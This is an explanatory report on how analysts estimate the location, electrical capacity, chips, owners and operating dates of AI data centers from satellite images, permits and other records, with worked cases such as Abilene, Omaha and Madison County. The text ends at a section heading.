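# Estimating who holds AI computing capacity from data center records, and using the estimates for governance and forecasting

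## What data center records are and what they can reveal

AI data centers are buildings full of chips designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Companies use them to create AI models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users. Both take large amounts of computing capacity, or *compute*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. An organization's stock of chips limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve, so a list of who holds how much compute would help show which companies and countries can build the most capable systems.

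Nobody publishes a complete record of AI supercomputers. Companies occasionally announce an impressive machine, but Pilz and colleagues observe that they are often vague about how many large systems they have and how big these are, because precise figures would help competitors. Governments knew more when public institutions owned more of the machines. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and governments increasingly lack data on the infrastructure in their own countries.

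Data centers are hard to build in secret because construction involves regulators, a power company and often thousands of workers. It also produces facility records, which are documents, images and measurements tied to a particular data center. Outsiders can use these records to estimate much of what the owner has not disclosed, though the size of the errors varies a good deal with the question.

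### What stands on a site

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an open database of AI data centers, treats neighboring buildings as one site if they run AI chips and share a chip owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings less than 10 km apart as neighboring.

Inside a data center, chips sit in servers, and servers sit in cabinets called racks. Network cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. AI racks differ from ordinary ones mainly in how much electricity they use. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 AI processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in other data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

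That electricity ends up as heat. Liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. This may be a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, or an air-cooled chiller, a large box with fans that pull outside air across refrigerator coils. Power comes in through a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the voltage from the grid, and some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines. If the supply fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until diesel generators take over. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of these generators.

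Most of a data center's power and cooling equipment grows with the size of its electrical load, and much of it cannot go indoors. Cooling units have to release heat into the open air, where a satellite can photograph them. Diesel generators pollute, so regulators normally require a permit for them. A large site is also hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025.

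Small data centers are hard to identify in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers only facilities of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city locations and lack the usual visual signature. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that Amazon's standard design shows no obvious fans from above, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

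### Units of capacity

Compute, in the strict sense, is how many operations per second the installed AI chips could perform at their theoretical peak. Real workloads run below that peak. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit performance. Numbers stored in eight bits are less precise, but chips process them faster, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer chips each count for more than one H100, so a million H100e can mean far fewer than a million chips.

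Electrical capacity can mean either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the peak power available to servers and network equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling, power conversion losses, lighting and other building loads. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). One entry for Abilene in Epoch AI's *Records* has 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power, so its peak PUE is 1.4. Ordinary PUE, which companies often advertise, compares average energy use over a period instead. It tends to be slightly lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days.

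An announcement of a "one-gigawatt data center" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the figure is IT power or total facility power. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power, which is 30% more. Actual consumption is lower, typically 60–80% of capacity, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. A meter reading and a design document for the same site can therefore differ by a third even when both are correct.

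Power is also an imprecise measure of compute. The largest site by IT power in that database, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW and an estimated 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, had less power (946 MW) but 1,112,000 H100e, about 50% more per megawatt. The two owners use different chips. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, nevertheless called power capacity one of the most useful proxies for compute, because operators hardly ever publish the performance of their hardware. They also warned that chips become more efficient with each generation, so a megawatt provides less computation in an old building than in a new one.

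Different companies may build a data center, own its chips and use them. A chip owner may run its chips in its own building or in one that a landlord operates (called colocation), and in either case it may rent the chips out online to somebody else. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Chip owners are easier to identify than users. Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for only 71, and labels each name as confident, likely or speculative.

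### The records and their weak points

The table lists the main types of record and what each can reveal about a site's location, power, chips, owner and dates. Access varies by country and even by county, so the third column describes typical access.

| Record | Who produces it | Who can see it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Space agencies and commercial imaging firms | Anyone; coarse images are free, sharp ones cost money | Location and construction dates directly; power through visible cooling equipment and substations; seldom the owner; never the chips |
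| Air permits | Developers apply, state or local regulators decide | The public, where regulators put files online | Location; power through generator and turbine ratings; often the facility owner; planned dates |
| Building permits and zoning files | Developers and local governments | The public in many places | Location, number of buildings, planned dates; sometimes the owner |
| Grid filings | Utilities and grid operators | Partly public; some only on request | Power and connection dates; the customer's name is often missing |
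| Tax agreements | Developers and local governments | Usually the public | Location and developer; sometimes planned size and dates |
| Company statements and securities filings | Developers, chip owners, suppliers, users | The public | Any of the five, at the company's discretion; the main direct source on chips |
| Statutory energy returns | Operators with a legal duty to report | The receiving authority; the public often sees only totals | Location, operator and power or energy use; rarely chips |

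Data center records are least informative about chips. Companies rarely disclose how many a site holds, although Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of AI chips for Abilene. In late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are a poor guide to the number of chips, their type and the power they consume. The objection still holds for chips but is now weaker for power, because analysts have learned to measure cooling equipment, which has to match the heat that the servers give off. Analysts usually estimate chip type from who owns the site and what that company was buying in the previous quarter, and satellite images cannot confirm the estimate.

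Permits describe what a company intends to build, and those plans can change. Crusoe cut its plans for another Texas site, Goodnight, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Press releases are even less reliable. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but images that the Federation of American Scientists examined show the frame only nearing completion around August. (Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".) Images show what had been built on a given day, but not what will be built later.

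*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a firm that sells a tracker of American projects, says developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. In a Texas air permit database, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. The pages were public, but people had to know to search for that name. Cleanview found no queue for data centers like the ones anyone can download for American power plants awaiting a grid connection.

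### How the public sources developed

The Top500, a ranking published twice a year since 1993, was for decades the standard reference on big computers. Owners enter voluntarily and must run a test called LINPACK, which occupies an expensive machine for no commercial benefit. The test measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. Pilz and colleagues report that Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on LINPACK, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster at 8-bit work.

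The TOP500 list largely misses the AI buildout. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) reports a top ten in which Eagle is the only system from a large cloud company. The others include government machines and two systems belonging to the Italian energy company Eni. The new leader, LineShine, is a Chinese system that is new to the list and draws about 42 MW. The New Carlisle data center has nearly 25 times that in IT power but is not in the top ten. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026, by far the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), but this probably does not reflect a slump in construction.

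Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey used public data and conversations with industry experts to estimate the number of large data centers worldwide. It estimated that there were between 110 and 225 data centers above 100 MW, and between 225 and 1,100 of 10 to 100 MW, with only 70% confidence in each range. Pilz and Heim judged it infeasible to separate AI facilities from the rest. The survey remains useful as an account of how the industry works, but it did not try to identify who held AI chips and could not have done so.

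Two years later, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues released a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, assembled mainly from company announcements and press reports. It has since continued as Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) opened a database that starts from satellite images and permits and checks companies' claims against them. It began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

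Private firms had been collecting such data for years and cover more buildings than Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and DC Byte more than 8,000, although these counts include data centers used for ordinary computing. The sources are much the same as Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis uses property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, and sells the resulting data to cloud companies, chip vendors and investors.

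Commercial databases have drawbacks that matter more than their price. Pilz and colleagues note that providers usually do not disclose their methods and sources, so an outsider cannot trace a surprising number back to a permit or a photograph. Licenses also restrict who may use the figures. Bordelon explains on Princeton University Library's website that the university's subscription to the 451 Research database, which covers more than 13,000 facilities, permits academic research at Princeton but no commercial use, including for internships. A government could buy such data for its own planning, but it would struggle to use them in an argument with a company or another state that asked how the figures were derived.

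Subscribers to paid datasets get detail that open sources lack. SemiAnalysis, for example, offers a building-by-building split of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts into training and inference. The split may well be right, but non-subscribers cannot judge it. Agreement between a paid figure and an open one is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may come from the same air permit.

Epoch AI, by contrast, lets anyone download and republish its data with credit, under the license in its *AI data centers* (2026), and links a sheet of calculations to every site. It also publishes its corrections in a changelog. *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026 the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in China fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. But publishing a source can make it unusable. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites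 cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or turned into malware.

### The order of the questions

Analysts try to answer the same questions whichever data they start from. The first is where the site is, because they need a location to order images and to know which permit office to search. The second is how much power the site can deliver to its computers, for which the outdoor equipment and the paperwork are the most direct evidence. They then ask how many chips that power would support, what type the chips are, who owns them, and who uses them. The last question is what will change as buildings now under construction fill up.

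These steps don't always happen in order. An analyst often needs at least a guess at the owner before counting chips, because Google's data centers mostly hold Google's own chips and Amazon's hold a large share of Trainium. But an error in one estimate still affects those based on it. If the power estimate is a fifth too high, the chip count and the owner's total will also be a fifth too high.

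## Finding sites and dating their construction

Most searches for a data center start from an existing mention of it. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. For instance, it first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and the data firm Aterio had reported the Goodnight site in Texas. Searching for one site can also reveal others nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site it hadn't known about.

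A lead often names only a city or county, so the analyst has to narrow it to a parcel, a plot of land in the county's property records. A permit application usually gives the address, and the property records give the parcel's registered owner. A recent satellite image shows whether the land has a data center. Epoch AI sometimes scans images of the whole area first and turns to permits only if that fails.

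The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead, because even very large ones can look too generic to recognize.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Apart from their substations and cooling equipment, data centers look like "massive, windowless warehouses", according to Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026). From above, both types of building have large, flat and often white roofs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests checking the edges of the building. If only trucks and loading areas are visible there, it is probably a warehouse.

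Epoch AI looks for a combination of external cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and sit around the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, each several feet across, while air-cooled chillers have many small fans in a grid. In blurrier images, the fans may appear only as dark holes.

Backup generators are pale rectangular boxes in a regular row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top. Gas turbines that provide a site's main power are larger, and their cylindrical stacks look round from above.

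An American substation is usually an open gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables on it. In China, substations are often inside rectangular buildings, recognizable mainly by the cables coming out of them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors to control their temperature. Someone who has only studied American sites could easily mistake an indoor substation for an office or storage building.

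Each feature is also found at other kinds of buildings. A factory may have a substation and a hospital has backup generators, but few other buildings need all three features on this scale. Even when a site has all three, the substation next to the data center may serve a neighboring property.

After finding a data center, analysts still have to determine whether it runs AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to be enough to tell AI data centers from others. Analysts therefore rely on other evidence, such as the owner, the date of construction and company statements. Epoch AI mostly limits its database to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, to focus on buildings designed for AI.

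*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) attempts this step with a statistical model trained on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built infrastructure. The model treats the rest as unknown rather than as non-AI, and it counts confirmed facilities in full and borderline ones in part. This seems sensible for estimating a national total, but it can't show what a particular building contains.

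Mixed sites are a source of error. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer Terawulf reported 245 MW of Bitcoin-mining capacity and only 22.5 MW of high-performance computing in September 2025. Counting the whole site as AI would have overstated its AI power almost twelvefold.

### Free and commercial images

Sentinel-2, a pair of European Union satellites, provides free images in which each pixel covers ten meters of ground. The sharpest commercial images have pixels of about 30 cm. The cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha have fans 5.5 meters across. Each fan is about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image but 18 pixels wide in a 30 cm image, which is enough for an analyst to count and measure the fans.

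| | Sentinel-2 | Commercial satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel size | 10 m | About 30 cm at the sharp end |
| Frequency | Every five days, clouds permitting | When somebody orders an image; older ones are easier to get |
| Price | Free | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer |
| What an analyst can see | Cleared land, roads, building outlines, roofs | Cooling units and their fans, generators, transformers, vehicles |

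The Federation of American Scientists says that recognizing the main equipment requires images at about 50 cm per pixel or sharper, and that seeing the small fans on chillers generally requires images sharper than 30 cm. Google Earth offers some sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date.

A recent high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars. At $1,000 apiece, buying one image a month of each of Epoch AI's 96 sites would cost about $1.15 million a year. In practice, analysts buy few. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists three high-resolution images for a campus where land clearing began in October 2023. Analysts can save money by following a site in the free images and buying a high-resolution one when equipment has probably arrived.

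In a webinar, the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American research and advocacy group, showed how to retrieve the free images for any coordinates using a personal computer and Google Earth Engine, an online archive of satellite data.

### What American permits contain

Developers in the United States typically need building, water and air-quality permits. The air permit covers exhaust from backup generators and any gas turbines. Developers are supposed to get it before bringing the generators to the site, so air permit files are useful early in a project.

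At a minimum, these files give the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Applications often also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the facility owner. One draft air permit that Epoch AI used included details of the cooling towers.

No single office holds all of these records. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list for a public tracker of data centers, lists regional air district registers, state energy commission dockets and a database of environmental reviews for California. For Virginia, it lists state air permits, inventories of backup generators and county land-use cases. The federal Environmental Protection Agency provides facility identifiers and enforcement histories. Ireland has comparable files in its local planning registers and industrial emissions licenses.

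Permit files don't cover equipment that a company installs without permission. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company removed some after complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

DataOne's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, is a more extreme case. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reports that the site had 62 gas-powered generators in August 2026. The state environmental agency had issued no permits for them and had no application under review. DataOne had applied to install more than 30 gas engines of another kind, but withdrew the application in May. An analyst using only the permit files would have found the wrong engines or none at all. The state fined DataOne $1.07 million in September,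 according to the *DataOne* entry in Baxtel's industry directory.

### Amazon's buildings in Madison County

Epoch AI began its search in Mississippi with a report that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County. Its analysts looked at images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found long buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

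The comparison mattered because Amazon's standard buildings lack the visible fans that are usually the best clue. It worked because Amazon repeats its designs. A company's first building of a new type would be harder to recognize.

A directory such as Baxtel could have shortened the search. It describes Amazon's Mississippi project as two complexes on a total of 1,700 acres, one at the Madison County Mega Site outside Canton and the other in Ridgeland.

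Epoch AI then dated the work at the Canton site. Land clearing began on October 2, 2023. On March 11, 2025, workers were still installing generators and chillers at the first five buildings. Epoch AI considers these buildings operational from June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for five months and the generators were in place by April 10. An October 2025 image confirmed that all five had cooling and backup generators. This is good evidence that the buildings were ready, but Epoch AI inferred the start date from the progress of construction.

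In June 2026 the sixth and seventh buildings had roofs but were not yet operational. Epoch AI assumes they will start operating nine months after getting their roofs, based on Amazon's buildings in Indiana. For the first group of buildings, it had inferred a gap of only five months. A roof alone therefore dates the start of operation to within several months at best, even for one company on one site.

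### Dating each stage

The Federation of American Scientists gives a sequence for reading construction images: site clearing, layout of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test the systems. Images date each stage only to an interval. If a roof is missing in one image and present in the next, it went on between the two. With Sentinel-2 and clear skies, that interval can be five days.

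The gap between observations is often much longer with commercial images. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* records a finished roof on one building on October 4, 2025. The next observation is from May 15, 2026, when four buildings had complete shells, generators and mostly finished landscaping. Epoch AI counts them as operational from that day, but they may have started operating months earlier or still have been waiting for servers.

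Land clearing is usually the easiest stage to date. Epoch AI traces the edge of the cleared area in Copernicus Browser, the free viewer for Sentinel-2, and checks earlier images to see what changed just before construction. At Khazna's Ajman site, a Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024 shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground. Khazna announced the start of the project the next day. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

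Bare ground is a clearer sign of construction in some places than in others. Janosov used Sentinel-2 to measure the land under 42 large American sites in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, and found that about 60% of it had been cropland and 26% was already developed. Fields are bare for part of every year, so an analyst should compare images from the same season, and on developed land there may be little to clear.

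Once the foundations are visible, an image may show details that the roof later hides. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use these details to estimate the planned number of rack rows, but it has not tested this against a finished building.

A building is close to complete when its cooling units and generators are in place, its substation is connected to the grid, and construction equipment has left. The grid connection can come last. According to Epoch AI's notes, republished in Globaia (2026), two data halls at Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio had their chillers while the substation was still unfinished. Epoch AI therefore dated the halls' operation to July 2024, after the end of construction. For the rest of the site, it could use state construction registrations, which gave a completion date of March 31, 2026.

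### Signs that a data center is running

Moving fans are among the best signs in an ordinary satellite image that a data center is operating. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such smears on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational. A few moving fans may only mean that engineers are testing the system. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports a small number of smears at a site still under construction, but does not count them as operation and keeps the capacity at zero.

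Water vapor from cooling towers is also good evidence that a site is operating, because it shows that the towers are removing heat. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* uses visible steam this way. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* uses snow, which it notes in the fan openings of some chillers at a Chinese site in December 2025. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off while the snow-free ones nearby were running.

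Parked cars alone are weak evidence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they show only that staff are probably on site, and the cars could belong to construction workers.

Thermal cameras measure heat directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly. SatVu, a British satellite company, has published a thermal image of an American data center that shows distinct heat signatures at its cooling systems and substations. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

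Drones can observe a site from closer range than satellites. SynMax, a data company, offers its clients thermal drone flights for $1,000, about the price of one commercial satellite image. In July 2026 it found cooling equipment giving off heat at a hall in Muskogee, Oklahoma, that was still reported as "under construction". SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* describes a flight over a Wisconsin site in August, two months after Microsoft announced that its first facility there was fully operational. Only sections of the cooling array were warm, which suggests that the load was partial and that "operational" can describe a building far from full output.

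Sources disagree most clearly about dates for the Vineland site, where Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* dates operation of the first 50 MW to early 2026, because an image from April showed about 30 chillers, enough for that load. SemiAnalysis had also estimated January or February. But SynMax found no heat at either of two units reported as online on a thermal imaging flight on June 3. SynMax's *Generators Running* reports the first unambiguous signs of operation on June 25, when about 25 of the 62 generators were hot and parts of the rooftop cooling were warm. Floodlight's thermal footage from August shows at least 45 generators running.

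SynMax has a commercial interest in showing that other trackers are wrong, but its flights are better evidence of when the hall took on a substantial load. The installed chillers show only that the hall could handle one. Both earlier estimates relied on the chillers, so they support each other less than they seem to. Generator start dates can also be misleading. The first generators at Vineland appear, from maintenance logs, to have started the previous October, long before the hall gave off visible heat, and they may have powered construction or tests.

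Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* lists the site's second AI building as operational from March 31, 2026, based on Terawulf's statements and images of finished equipment. However, a drone video from May 8 showed no moving fans. The video alone can't establish whether the building was idle or its load was too light to need the fans on a cool day.

Pollution can also help identify sites with their own gas plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) detected pollution from the plant that powers Colossus 2, using a NASA satellite that observes the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers about nine square kilometers, so the method suits large plants without other big polluters nearby. It also measures the power plant rather than the data center, and Colossus 2's plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, across a state border.

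### Where the procedure fails

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* attributes gaps in Epoch AI's map partly to state and local laws that leave some construction records unpublished. Without permit records, an analyst can still track buildings under construction but has little evidence of what the owner will build next on uncleared land.

Images also go out of date. The newest image listed for Alibaba's Zhangbei site is from December 22, 2025, and shows construction equipment beside one building and some chillers that appear idle. Epoch AI assumes that three more buildings became operational on January 3, 2026, which doubles the site's estimated compute from 16,000 to 32,000 H100e. The assumption is reasonable given how little work remained, but no later image supports it. Persistent cloud cover can cause similar gaps at sites that analysts would otherwise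 check often.

Even after an analyst has found a building, it is harder to tell when it is ready if its cooling isn't visible. The two Mississippi sites have no exposed fans to watch for movement, so Epoch AI lists their cooling type as unknown and relies on shells, generators and landscaping to decide when they are ready. Epoch AI expects this Amazon design to become less viable as chips produce more heat in the same space.

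Companies can also put AI chips in existing buildings. xAI has about 12,400 Nvidia chips in part of a shared data center in Atlanta, according to Epoch AI notes republished by Globaia. There was no new campus to spot, and the cooling equipment also serves other tenants. Epoch AI learned of the chips from a press report based on documents filed with a county development authority. It could only estimate that the chips started running around February 2025, when the report appeared.

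## Estimating a site's electrical capacity

A data center's cooling has to match the heat from its servers, so Epoch AI has developed a procedure that uses the cooling equipment outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside can use.

### From fans to megawatts

The first step is to identify the type of cooling. Because cooling towers evaporate water, they remove much more heat per fan than air-cooled chillers or dry coolers, which only blow air across coils. The type can vary between buildings at the same site. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* (2026) describes a Texas site where one building has dry coolers and another has Google's usual evaporative towers. An analyst who assumed that both buildings used the same cooling would badly misestimate the capacity of one of them.

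The analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and a unit's floor area. The units at Abilene, which Epoch AI recognized as air-cooled chillers, have 24 fans each. Sites with cooling towers may also have water-cooled chillers, which the Federation of American Scientists says are usually indoors. If some are outside, the analyst shouldn't add their capacity to the towers' capacity, because the same heat passes through both.

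To convert these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It used regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, to predict a unit's cooling capacity from its visible features. Chillers and cooling towers have separate equations. The capacity per unit then goes into two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

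Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The formula includes a cooling overhead because power supplies and lights add to the heat from the servers. The cooling system therefore has to handle more than the IT power but less than the total facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

For peak PUE, Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence of a different value. The 1.4 is a rounded average of two published figures. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for AI sites with Nvidia chips. Hyperscalers tend to be more efficient. For example, Google's ordinary PUE, which is lower than the peak value, averaged 1.09 in 2025.

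These defaults can be wrong for a particular site. Cooling accounts for 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't reach the IT equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives an average design PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 for its data centers, below the 1.4 that Epoch AI applies to Abilene. Both figures could be right if Crusoe means ordinary PUE.

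An error in peak PUE matters most when the analyst starts from a figure for the whole site. If a site can draw 140 MW in total, its IT power is 100 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 but 117 MW at 1.2.

### Seven towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these features, Epoch AI's model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

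A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The towers' nominal capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's prediction was less than 1% below this figure.

This is good evidence that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating, but weaker evidence that it can predict IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would convert 210.5 MW to at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW per building.

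Much of the difference probably comes from what "nominal" means. By industry convention, nominal capacity assumes that a tower cools the water by 10°F. A tower that cools the same flow by 5°F removes half as much heat. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on the operating point. If the Omaha towers removed heat at half their nominal capacity and one of the seven were a spare, they could support 75 to 90 MW of IT power, which would fit the listed 79 MW, although other combinations would fit too.

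The same figure appears at Google's Council Bluffs (East) site in Iowa, where Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* gives three buildings a combined 237 MW, or 79 MW each. The third building also has seven towers. If 79 MW is wrong for this kind of Google building, the error will repeat across sites and won't average out in the company's total.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had to compare its predictions with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

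Errors at new sites are likely to be larger. The model initially had a higher maximum error, and Epoch AI then tuned it partly on the same reference data, so the comparison is not an independent test. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80% of its IT power figures will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For a 100 MW estimate, that range is 71 to 140 MW.

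Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI used its cooling tower equation on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

Checking floor area is a simple way to catch this kind of mistake. The eight Abilene buildings cover 4 million square feet, according to Crusoe, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives each of them 103 MW of IT power. At that density, 1.5 GW would need about 7 million square feet. But the check works only if the answer is implausible. If the wrong equation gave 150 MW for a building that had 60 MW, the result would look like an ordinary AI data center.

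The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, so analysts have to rely on other evidence of their power.

### Generators, turbines, substations and stated power

Backup generators are often the easiest alternative, because air permits give their capacities. Operators often size them to carry the whole site at peak load, including the cooling. Forty 3 MW generators would then imply 120 MW of total facility power, or 100 MW of IT power at a hyperscaler's site. That estimate is too high if some generators are spares, and too low if the operator backs up only part of the load, which Epoch AI says is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

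Gas turbines are harder to interpret because they may be the main supply, a backup or a stopgap until the grid connection is ready. The Texas Tribune reports that the Abilene site's developers got permission in 2024 for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines were only for backup, although the permits allow them to run continuously. But in April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described the site's supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power.

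A notice from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists five of the turbines at 34.1 MW each, and Crusoe puts the whole gas plant at 350 MW, less than a third of the 1.2 GW it planned for the Abilene campus. An analyst who assumed that the turbines powered everything would have greatly underestimated the site's capacity.

The opposite mistake is possible at Colossus 2. State records cited in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* show 1,771 MW of turbines at its gas plant in August 2026, while the computers needed nearly 1 GW. Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would have needed at most about 1.4 GW. A site that generates its own power also needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, which may explain much of the difference.

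A substation's rating limits how much power a site can draw through it, but builders often install that capacity long before the servers arrive. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by Mortenson, the construction firm that built the site's substations, describes one of 200 MW and another of 1 GW. The larger one was fully energized on March 10, 2026, when Epoch AI considered only two of the eight buildings operational. Adding the two ratings to estimate the capacity in use would have overstated it about fourfold. Counting transformers can also mislead, because Mortenson designed the larger substation with a spare that stays in service.

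A substation can also look too small for the buildings it serves. Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation, with its 2024 expansion, sufficient for the first two buildings, but recorded their total facility power as 288 MW. The expansion may have raised the substation's rating above 200 MW, and five gas turbines were already in place. The two buildings might also have drawn less than their peak power.

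Grid notices can help estimate the capacity of buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI found a construction notice for a transmission line that would add 100 MW at one site by July 2027. Epoch AI assumed all of it was for the fifth building. The site's projected IT power rises by 83 MW when that building opens, which is 100 MW divided by a peak PUE of 1.2.

Epoch AI found that companies' own figures for the Stargate sites mix IT power and total facility power. The developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI estimates about 2 GW in total, because the summers are hot and the closed-loop cooling uses more energy than evaporative cooling would. Someone who mistook Vantage's figure for the total and divided it by 1.4 to convert it to IT power would get 1 GW, which is 29% too low.

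### Eight buildings in Abilene

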